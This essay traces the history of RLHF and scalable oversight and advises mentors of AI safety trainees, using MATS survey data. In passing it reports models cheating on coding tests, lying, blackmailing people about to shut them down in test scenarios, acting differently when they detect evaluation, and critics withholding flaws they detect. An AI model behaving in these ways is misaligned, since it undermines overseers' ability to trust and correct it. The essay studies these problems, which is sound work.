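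A researcher from the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague said that in early 2023 the group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to work through a problem. It decided not to write about them and continued its theoretical work. According to the researcher, the group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026. This could explain much of what Ngo describes without anyone deceiving themselves, because the groups that publish such ideas grow and end up as most of the field.

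### Did the next step ever come?

Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, "this next thing never came". He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and says neither went very far.

For the book project, finished in 2021, Wu and his colleagues trained a model to summarise short passages, then to summarise those summaries, until a single one covered the whole book. A labeller could judge any one step without reading the rest. The final summaries were as good as human ones for only about 5% of the books.

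Other projects gave the human judge an AI critic. In 2022 Saunders, Wu, Leike and others found that criticisms written by a model helped people notice more of the flaws in summaries. But their tests also suggested that models fail to mention some of the flaws they can detect, which is a problem if people depend on them for warnings. By 2024 an OpenAI team that included Leike had trained critics for computer code. For naturally occurring mistakes in AI-written code, people preferred the model's criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist.

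Debate did fairly well in larger tests the same year. In a study led by Akbir Khan, two AI models argued about a story, quoting from it, before human judges who had not read it. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Part of that gain must come simply from hearing about the text. When researchers at DeepMind gave AI judges the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

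All of these were tasks that a person could check with enough time, so researchers could tell whether the method had worked. The original plan was meant for tasks that nobody can check. Anthropic got closer to those in 2025, when its scalable oversight team spent much of the year on hard, "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success. In January 2026 Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that the team had not made much progress and did not really know why. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for don't benefit from more reasoning, so their techniques could add little.

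Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, was more positive in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He said basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that all the leading companies use some version of scalable oversight, but that researchers still cannot prove, even in a simplified mathematical model of superintelligence, that any of these methods would work reliably.

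The companies have mostly adopted feedback from AI. Under the 2018 plans, AI assistants would help a person who still made the final judgment. In Anthropic's constitutional method, people write the principles and a model makes many of the judgments. Irving believes that since OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, companies have also had models grade fuzzy tasks during training. He wasn't at a company in that period and doesn't know for certain. He thinks this kind of grading works up to a point and then breaks down. Ngo suspects Anthropic now uses AI help so widely that it can't reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it.

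Ngo is right that nobody has produced a method people could rely on when they can't check the work themselves, though he is wrong if he means that nobody took the next step. He expects scalable oversight, like RLHF, to produce useful training data for current models but fail to supervise much more capable ones. Companies have a commercial incentive to develop it whether or not they worry about losing control, because they have already trained models on most of the tasks that a computer can score and need some way of grading the rest.

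### Leike's case that alignment looks solvable

Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. He had been nervous early in 2025 because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning and the new models cheated on coding tests and lied. In test scenarios, most of them were willing to blackmail people who were about to shut them down. He wrote an internal memo about this at Anthropic but later decided it had not aged well.

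He changed his mind because of results from automated auditing. An AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave, for example by casting it as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and a second AI judges what the model did. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and so did OpenAI's and Google's. Anthropic's fixes were simple. It added some example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and artificial data for the reward model, and behaviour such as blackmail fell to almost nothing in its tests.

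Leike accepts that none of this solves the problem of supervising AI whose actions people cannot understand. He thinks people can leave that problem to a trustworthy AI system that does alignment research as well as they do, as the Superalignment team had planned. People could still follow the work of a system at that level, because it would be in their own field. The system could make up for any lack of good judgment by trying many more ideas and replicating the most interesting results many times.

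One reader replied that human science corrects its errors because different groups make different mistakes. Copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so replicating a result many times might only make everyone more confident in a shared error. People can't solve this by checking a few judgment calls, because a model makes dozens of them while writing code for an experiment, such as what to plot and which patterns to report. This is a serious objection to Leike's plan because it applies even if each copy is as good as a human researcher.

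Irving, a co-author of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explained part of its argument to 80,000 Hours with the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. During development, the team sometimes trained a version that looked superhuman when it played against itself but lost badly to a person. They could see the problem and fixed it. Developers eventually notice a mistake about capabilities because the resulting model is weak, but if they make a mistake about the alignment of a superintelligent model, it might take over before they can try again. Automated research could therefore keep improving capabilities by trial and error while missing the errors that matter most for safety.

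Leike calls the audits very imperfect. Anthropic uses them to guide its training, so the scores could improve more than the behaviour does. The 2020 team measured this kind of over-optimisation in summaries. A model might also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. In a lecture in Toronto in November, Christiano said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

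Leike had considered this possibility. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognize when it was being tested, and the final model recognized tests less often and behaved better. He concluded that this awareness explained little of the progress, but said he could not speak for other companies' models. His evidence also predates Christiano's warning by a year.

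Leike and his critics agree that the main difficulty will come with superhuman models. He said researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. According to Transformer, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, and Greenblatt both expect overseeing smarter systems to be the crucial problem. Amodei expects trouble at the same point, and has put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were producing mathematical results faster than people could read them. Computers can check the proofs, but not whether alignment researchers have asked the right question.

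### Irving and Christiano on slowing down

In explaining why he joined the British government, Irving admitted that he was uneasy about safety work inside companies. Ngo considers this explanation the closest Irving has come to a retrospective. When Irving left in 2026, he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that his reasons for joining still held. He has since become more direct about what others should do, telling 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies, though not all, should leave and join governments. He argued that the companies have plenty of such people and would make up for some of the work each one had been doing.

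Irving said AI development should slow down "now", and that a careful analysis would probably put the right time in the past. He thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two or three years. Resolution argued in its launch post that before the companies train a superintelligent system, their experiments are unlikely to make them confident that it will turn out well.

Irving thinks even a pause of a few months would help, because safer training methods may be two to ten times slower and a company in an all-out race would not use them. In 2018 Christiano had hoped to avoid a choice between safer methods and competitive ones, but Irving now thinks governments may have to make it possible for companies to use methods that cannot compete. He also believes a slowdown would happen if fewer than ten people agreed to it, including the heads of the AI companies and a few national leaders.

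According to the summary of his November interview with Patel, Christiano thinks developers can cope with reward-maximising agents for the next few generations of models by building better graders and fixing the flaws the agents exploit. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better-than-even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope he describes is that AI systems will work out the answer while they are rapidly improving. This is close to Leike's plan, but Christiano describes it with much less confidence.

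In Toronto, as Gibbs reported, he said developers should probably slow down immediately, by not training bigger and smarter models, until they have the means to slow down later when the danger is greater. He also said companies keep going because each believes that if it doesn't do something, someone else will, and warned that this could lead to a race to the bottom.

Christiano defended RLHF in 2023 partly by saying that someone was bound to develop it. He can believe that and still object, without contradicting himself, when companies use such predictions as an excuse. But the prediction is less reliable when the people making it are also the most likely competitors. *What just happened?* points out that in 2022 the main potential rivals to ChatGPT came from other researchers who said they were motivated by alignment and justified their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway.

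## What does this history imply for people who mentor newcomers?

In November 2018, Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast how to become a safety engineer quickly. Ziegler had been working on human feedback at OpenAI for about four months. Olsson had left a doctoral program in computational neuroscience with a master's degree, joined OpenAI as a software engineer, and then moved to Google Brain. Both thought other people could do the same.

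Their advice, as Wiblin and Harris summarised it, was to "just dive in". Ziegler had taken a list of 50 important papers on deep reinforcement learning, read one or two a day, and tried to reproduce a handful, sometimes programming for 12 hours a day. It was almost his first serious machine learning project, and he filled the gaps in his statistics and linear algebra as he found them. He thought it mattered most to practise exactly what the job would require. Olsson wrote a step-by-step guide to go with the episode. She told software engineers that even an ordinary programming job at an organisation that used machine learning would bring them closer.

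This was good advice for getting hired, but product teams would soon want the same skills, and practising them does not teach anyone which uses reduce risk. Olsson did warn that AI safety was "not one thing", and that people should work out which problems they expected to matter before choosing what to learn. Ziegler also said openly that most of OpenAI was trying to push AI forward, and that the safety team tried to use those advances to make aligned systems.

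Christiano gave more direct advice in 2021, a few months after he left OpenAI, when someone asked whether people interested in alignment should still apply there. He was tentatively enthusiastic. He thought alignment might be manageable, and that people might fail only because they did a poor job in the crucial period. He expected teams that had practised on the best models and built up influence among their colleagues to do better. If alignment needed big new ideas, somebody would still have to test and apply them. He called such teams "an unusually unambiguous good thing", though he also suggested applying to DeepMind, Google and his own research center.

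When Christiano gave this advice, OpenAI had already given customers its first instruction-following models. A newcomer who took it might have worked on AI critics for human judges, on InstructGPT, or on both. Three years later Leike resigned, saying that his team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Christiano's reasons for wanting these teams still make sense, but "unambiguous" was too strong, because the teams' value depended on later decisions by the company's leaders.

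Career guides continued to use Ziegler and Olsson as examples. *AI safety researcher career review*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Ziegler's six weeks of preparation and the route that had by then taken Olsson to Anthropic. Two successful cases show that a fast way in exists, but not how many of the people who take it end up working on the problems that drew them to the field.

### Should newcomers have left RLHF to the companies?

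Before ChatGPT existed, Sam Marks set out the case for research on human feedback in *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a page of short posts and discussion on LessWrong. He was a newcomer at the time, and described himself as a random person who had been learning about the subject lately, not an active researcher.

Another user offered him the opposite view, but was unsure about it and had not thought about it much. AI companies would obviously train their systems on human feedback, the user wrote, because they want products that do what people ask. People worry about AI because they think this won't be enough. The user suggested that safety researchers, who have limited time, should leave RLHF to the companies and study how it could fail. For example, a model might learn to do whatever earns approval instead of what people want.

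Marks agreed with it as a general rule but thought there could be exceptions. RLHF research might be so useful for alignment that it was worth doing even though others were also doing it. Safety researchers might also try versions that companies would not bother with, such as Redwood Research's attempt to make a text filter's mistakes extremely rare. He was encouraged that people now assumed developers would use something like RLHF, when ten years earlier they had wondered how anyone could write human values into a reward function.

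The rule looks right for someone who entered the field in 2022. OpenAI had just made InstructGPT the default for its customers, so it had good reason to pay for ordinary RLHF. The rule is harder to apply to 2017, when most machine learning researchers thought the method impractical. Within five years, about the length of a doctorate, a project that nobody else will do can become one that companies will fund, so a mentor has to keep asking whether others would do the work.

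Some of Marks's evidence was wrong. He confused the 2020 paper on summarising Reddit posts with the later project on summarising books. He also thought Redwood had used RLHF, until its report showed that it had trained a classifier to filter text. He had heard about Redwood's results "through the grapevine". Newcomers often have to judge projects on information like this, and a mentor who knows the people involved can correct it.

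Harvard's AI safety student group had the same trouble. Its members had split into optimists and pessimists about RLHF, so the group asked for reading in *Recommend HAIST resources for assessing the value of RLHF*. The optimists thought it was worth trying to learn more from each human judgment and to improve oversight with methods such as debate.

Marks is now a MATS mentor himself. According to MATS's *Sam Marks*, he was one of 31 fellows in its summer 2022 programme, and by 2026 he was leading Anthropic's scalable oversight team. His mentor profile, MATS's *Samuel Marks*, calls his team Cognitive Oversight and lists detecting lies as one of its problems, including lies that nobody could spot from the model's answers alone. This is close to what the other user had recommended, because ordinary RLHF rewards a lie that the judge believes.

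Marks also passes on practical knowledge. The most common mistake he sees in alignment experiments is using supervised fine-tuning to train a model to predict whole conversations, so it learns to write the user's questions as well as the assistant's answers. He wrote that he sees this mistake in almost every project he supervises. Researchers should calculate the loss only on the assistant's words. A trainee who learns to do this will run better safety experiments, and will also be more useful to a company that trains chatbots.

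### Three tests for a project

Christiano, Marks and Ngo have each described a way of judging research that a mentor could use. None of them proposed their method as a test for trainees' projects, and using the three together is an inference from what they wrote.

In his 2023 retrospective, Christiano judged a project by whether it addressed a failure that matters. He wanted researchers to study rare disasters, answers that people can't check, and cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. He also wanted them to create small laboratory examples of the behaviour they feared, such as a model that behaves well until it has a chance to cheat.

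Marks asks whether he would be happy for every AI developer to have his results. This test guards against favouring one company, but he cannot use it to judge whether the results would make the whole industry move faster.

Ngo's test has two parts. In *What just happened?*, he first advises people to assume that they are choosing for many others as well as themselves, because some will copy them and others who reason the same way will tend to make the same choice anyway. He thinks underestimating your influence is worse than overestimating it, because your decision matters most when your influence is large. Second, he advises people to state in advance which beliefs a decision depends on, and to say so publicly if those beliefs turn out to be wrong or their reasons change. He gives Anthropic as an example, arguing that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance capabilities,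 employees and outsiders could have responded properly when the company started advancing them.

The original human-feedback project addressed a real failure and the team published its methods, so it would have passed both Christiano's test and Marks's. Those tests would not have prevented whatever harm the work did. Ngo's test might have helped more. Christiano had expected debate to give interesting results on much smaller models than it turned out to need. If the team had said in 2018 what it would do in case those results did not arrive, it would have had a reason to stop and reconsider before the method went into products.

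### Trying the tests on three projects

Suppose a mentor has three trainees, each with three months and a small open model. The projects and numbers here are invented.

- **A cheaper reward model.** The trainee tries to match the accuracy of 30,000 human comparisons with only 10,000, by asking people about the pairs that the reward model finds hardest to predict.
- **A study of misled graders.** The trainee trains a model to please graders who have two minutes for each answer. Experts then check the same answers without a time limit.
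- **Help for human raters.** The trainee builds an AI critic that points out possible flaws in long technical reports, then tests whether raters who use it find more of the mistakes hidden in them.

| Project | Does it address a failure that matters? | Would you want every developer to have the result? | Would you want many others to choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper reward model | Not as it stands | Probably | No |
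| Misled graders | Yes | The findings, but perhaps not the model | Yes |
| Help for raters | Yes | Depends how much it speeds up AI | Disputed |

In 2015, making feedback cheaper was safety research, because the expense kept researchers from studying feedback at all. Companies can now pay for comparisons or get AI systems to make them, so the first trainee would mostly be saving them money. The project still passes Marks's test, since the trainee may be delighted to give the method to everyone, but that only shows that the trainee isn't favouring one company. If a hundred trainees chose projects like this, training would get cheaper and nobody new would be working on the mistakes that human judges can't see.

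The mentor could improve the project by changing the task to one that is slow to judge. If it takes an expert a week to judge one research report, needing only a third as many judgments might make training on them possible. That project would be much closer to the problem Christiano cares about.

In the study of misled graders, suppose the graders accept 60% of the answers before training and 75% afterwards, while experts find 50% correct both times. The model has learned to persuade people without becoming more accurate. This would be a small, measurable version of a serious failure, and studies with other subjects and other kinds of grader would add to the result rather than repeat it. Marks's question is hard to answer here, because every developer should know about the result, but a model trained to fool people who are in a hurry would also be useful to a fraudster. The trainee could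 publish the measurements and keep the model private. Before starting, the trainee could also write down what size of gap would count as evidence against the worry, which would satisfy the second part of Ngo's test.

Of the three, help for raters is the closest to the plans of 2018, and the tests give the most conflicting results for it. Christiano recommended giving human judges better tools, but Marks finds his own research harder to publish when it makes models more valuable. Ngo thinks grading tasks without a clear test of success might be the next big obstacle to more capable AI. If he is right, a large group of trainees who removed that obstacle could speed up AI more than they made it safer.

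The results could also be misleading. Suppose raters find 30 of 100 hidden mistakes on their own and 55 with the critic. The critic will miss some mistakes, and raters who trust it may stop looking for those. The trainee should therefore keep a separate count of the mistakes the critic missed. Giving a group of unaided raters an extra hour would also help. If they do as well as the raters with the critic, the tool saves time but doesn't help people judge work that is beyond them. A trainee who promised in advance to change direction after that result would have a good answer to part of Ngo's objection, though not to his worry about what happens if the tool works.

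Of the three, a mentor could most easily defend choosing the study of misled graders. The choice between the other two depends on how much the mentor worries about speeding up AI, and the tests can't settle that.

### Where do trainees go?

In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS said it had trained 446 fellows in four years. It reported that about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded safety start-ups. MATS specified in another version of the announcement that these figures cover people who graduated before 2025. The call for applicants does not give a response rate or define safety work.

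Richards reported that 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, had replied to an earlier, more informative survey by mid-2024. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (methods for limiting the harm a misaligned AI could do), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) said they worked on capabilities.

The response rate was 46%, so about 85 people did not reply. If all of them were working in alignment, the true share would be about 90%. If none were, it would be about 36%. The real figure is probably well inside that range, but people who have left a field may be less likely to answer its surveys.

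The categories are also uncertain. MATS later listed three alumni who had chosen "capabilities", two of whom had replied too late to be included in the statistics. One worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which teaches a model to predict text before post-training. Another described their job as both alignment and pretraining at Anthropic. The third was supporting start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which many people would not call capabilities work. Someone who trained a company's chatbot to refuse dangerous requests could also reasonably have chosen "alignment".

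The newest detailed survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, about 28% of the 446 fellows. In most groups, 50% to 80% or more said they worked at a safety organisation, but MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. The survey's figures for jobs at leading AI companies are too inconsistent to use. Asked what had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. Mentors therefore affect where people get hired as well as what they learn.

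One researcher reviewed the profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships by hand and estimated that about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. A MATS staff member estimated that eight of the program's alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. That ratio is much less favourable than the one in the 2024 survey, which had 56 people in alignment and one in capabilities.

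Defenders of these programmes reply that safety has so few researchers that even an equal split of trainees between safety and capabilities would help. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each lowers the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But the history of RLHF is a reason not to rely on headcounts. The first paper had only six authors, and they all thought of it, or could have thought of it, as safety research. A programme could send every trainee into a job labelled "safety" and still speed up AI.

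None of these figures shows what the trainees would have done without the programme. Critics have suggested tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place and comparing them with those who narrowly got in. The comparison would be cheap, and no mentor would have to take a trainee they didn't want. It would reveal little about the strongest trainees, who may account for most of a programme's effect. But it would be much better evidence than asking graduates whether the programme helped them.

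### Should a trainee take a job at an AI company?

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (January 2026) that "all safety work is capabilities work", because people are keener to build and use a system once they can steer it. He was 50-50 on RLHF and thought somebody else would soon have developed it.

Kidd's advice on company jobs depends on the kind of research. He doesn't think people need the newest models for most interpretability work, which studies what happens inside a network. Open models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama are about as capable as the best models of a year or so earlier, and researchers outside the companies do excellent work on them. He sees a better case for access to the strongest models in scalable oversight and control, because some worrying behaviour may appear only once a model is too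 capable for a weaker one to supervise. A mentor can therefore ask which experiment the trainee could do only at a company. Irving goes further and thinks many safety researchers at the companies should move to governments.

Taking such a job also lets people learn how a company trains its models, and they may be able to change what it does. If they leave, the public is more likely to listen to them. A researcher from the Prague group on complex systems pointed to Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left, and then warned the public about the risks. The researcher thought that someone with even better judgment might never have joined, and that hardly anyone would then have noticed them.

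The same researcher also explained how a company job can distort someone's judgment. People seldom decide to do harm for money, but their beliefs shift gradually until the well-paid, respected choice seems harmless or even helpful. Intelligent people are still vulnerable because they find better justifications. Another commenter on *What just happened?* was glad that Kokotajlo had spent time at OpenAI, but would tell the average MATS trainee not to take even a policy job there. The commenter doubted that most trainees could notice the pressure on them, or even knew the main arguments about catastrophic risk very well.

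MATS's selection process doesn't settle whether this is true. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 programme. Applicants to the empirical track were scored 50% on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills, with no separate score for understanding the risks. But applicants also explained their motivation, and mentors made the final choices, so a mentor who cares about that understanding can select for it. They can also teach it.

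Ngo thinks nearly all the value of his and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI came from learning to deal with people who might mislead them. He doesn't recommend working there to learn this, because neither of them had planned to learn it and he believes most alignment researchers there got worse at it. Examples like Kokotajlo are also misleading because people who leave and speak out become well known, while those who slowly change their minds and stay do not.

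Mentors have their own interests too. MATS recruits many of them from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One commenter on *Simon Lermen's Shortform* suspected that the share from AI companies had grown, but had no count to support this. A mentor employed by a company can describe the work there accurately, but may find it hard to recommend that a trainee go elsewhere. The trainee would be sensible to ask someone outside the company as well, though this too is an inference from the history and not advice from any of these mentors.

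Ngo's advice about stating reasons in advance would be particularly useful before someone accepts an offer. A trainee could write down which team they are joining, what they expect to be able to publish, and what would make them leave, such as a move from oversight research to product training or too little computing power for safety research. They could give their mentor a copy and agree to review it together after a year. No mentor in these discussions has described doing this, but it would take very little effort, and the trainee would set the conditions before salary, colleagues and company shares made them harder to apply.
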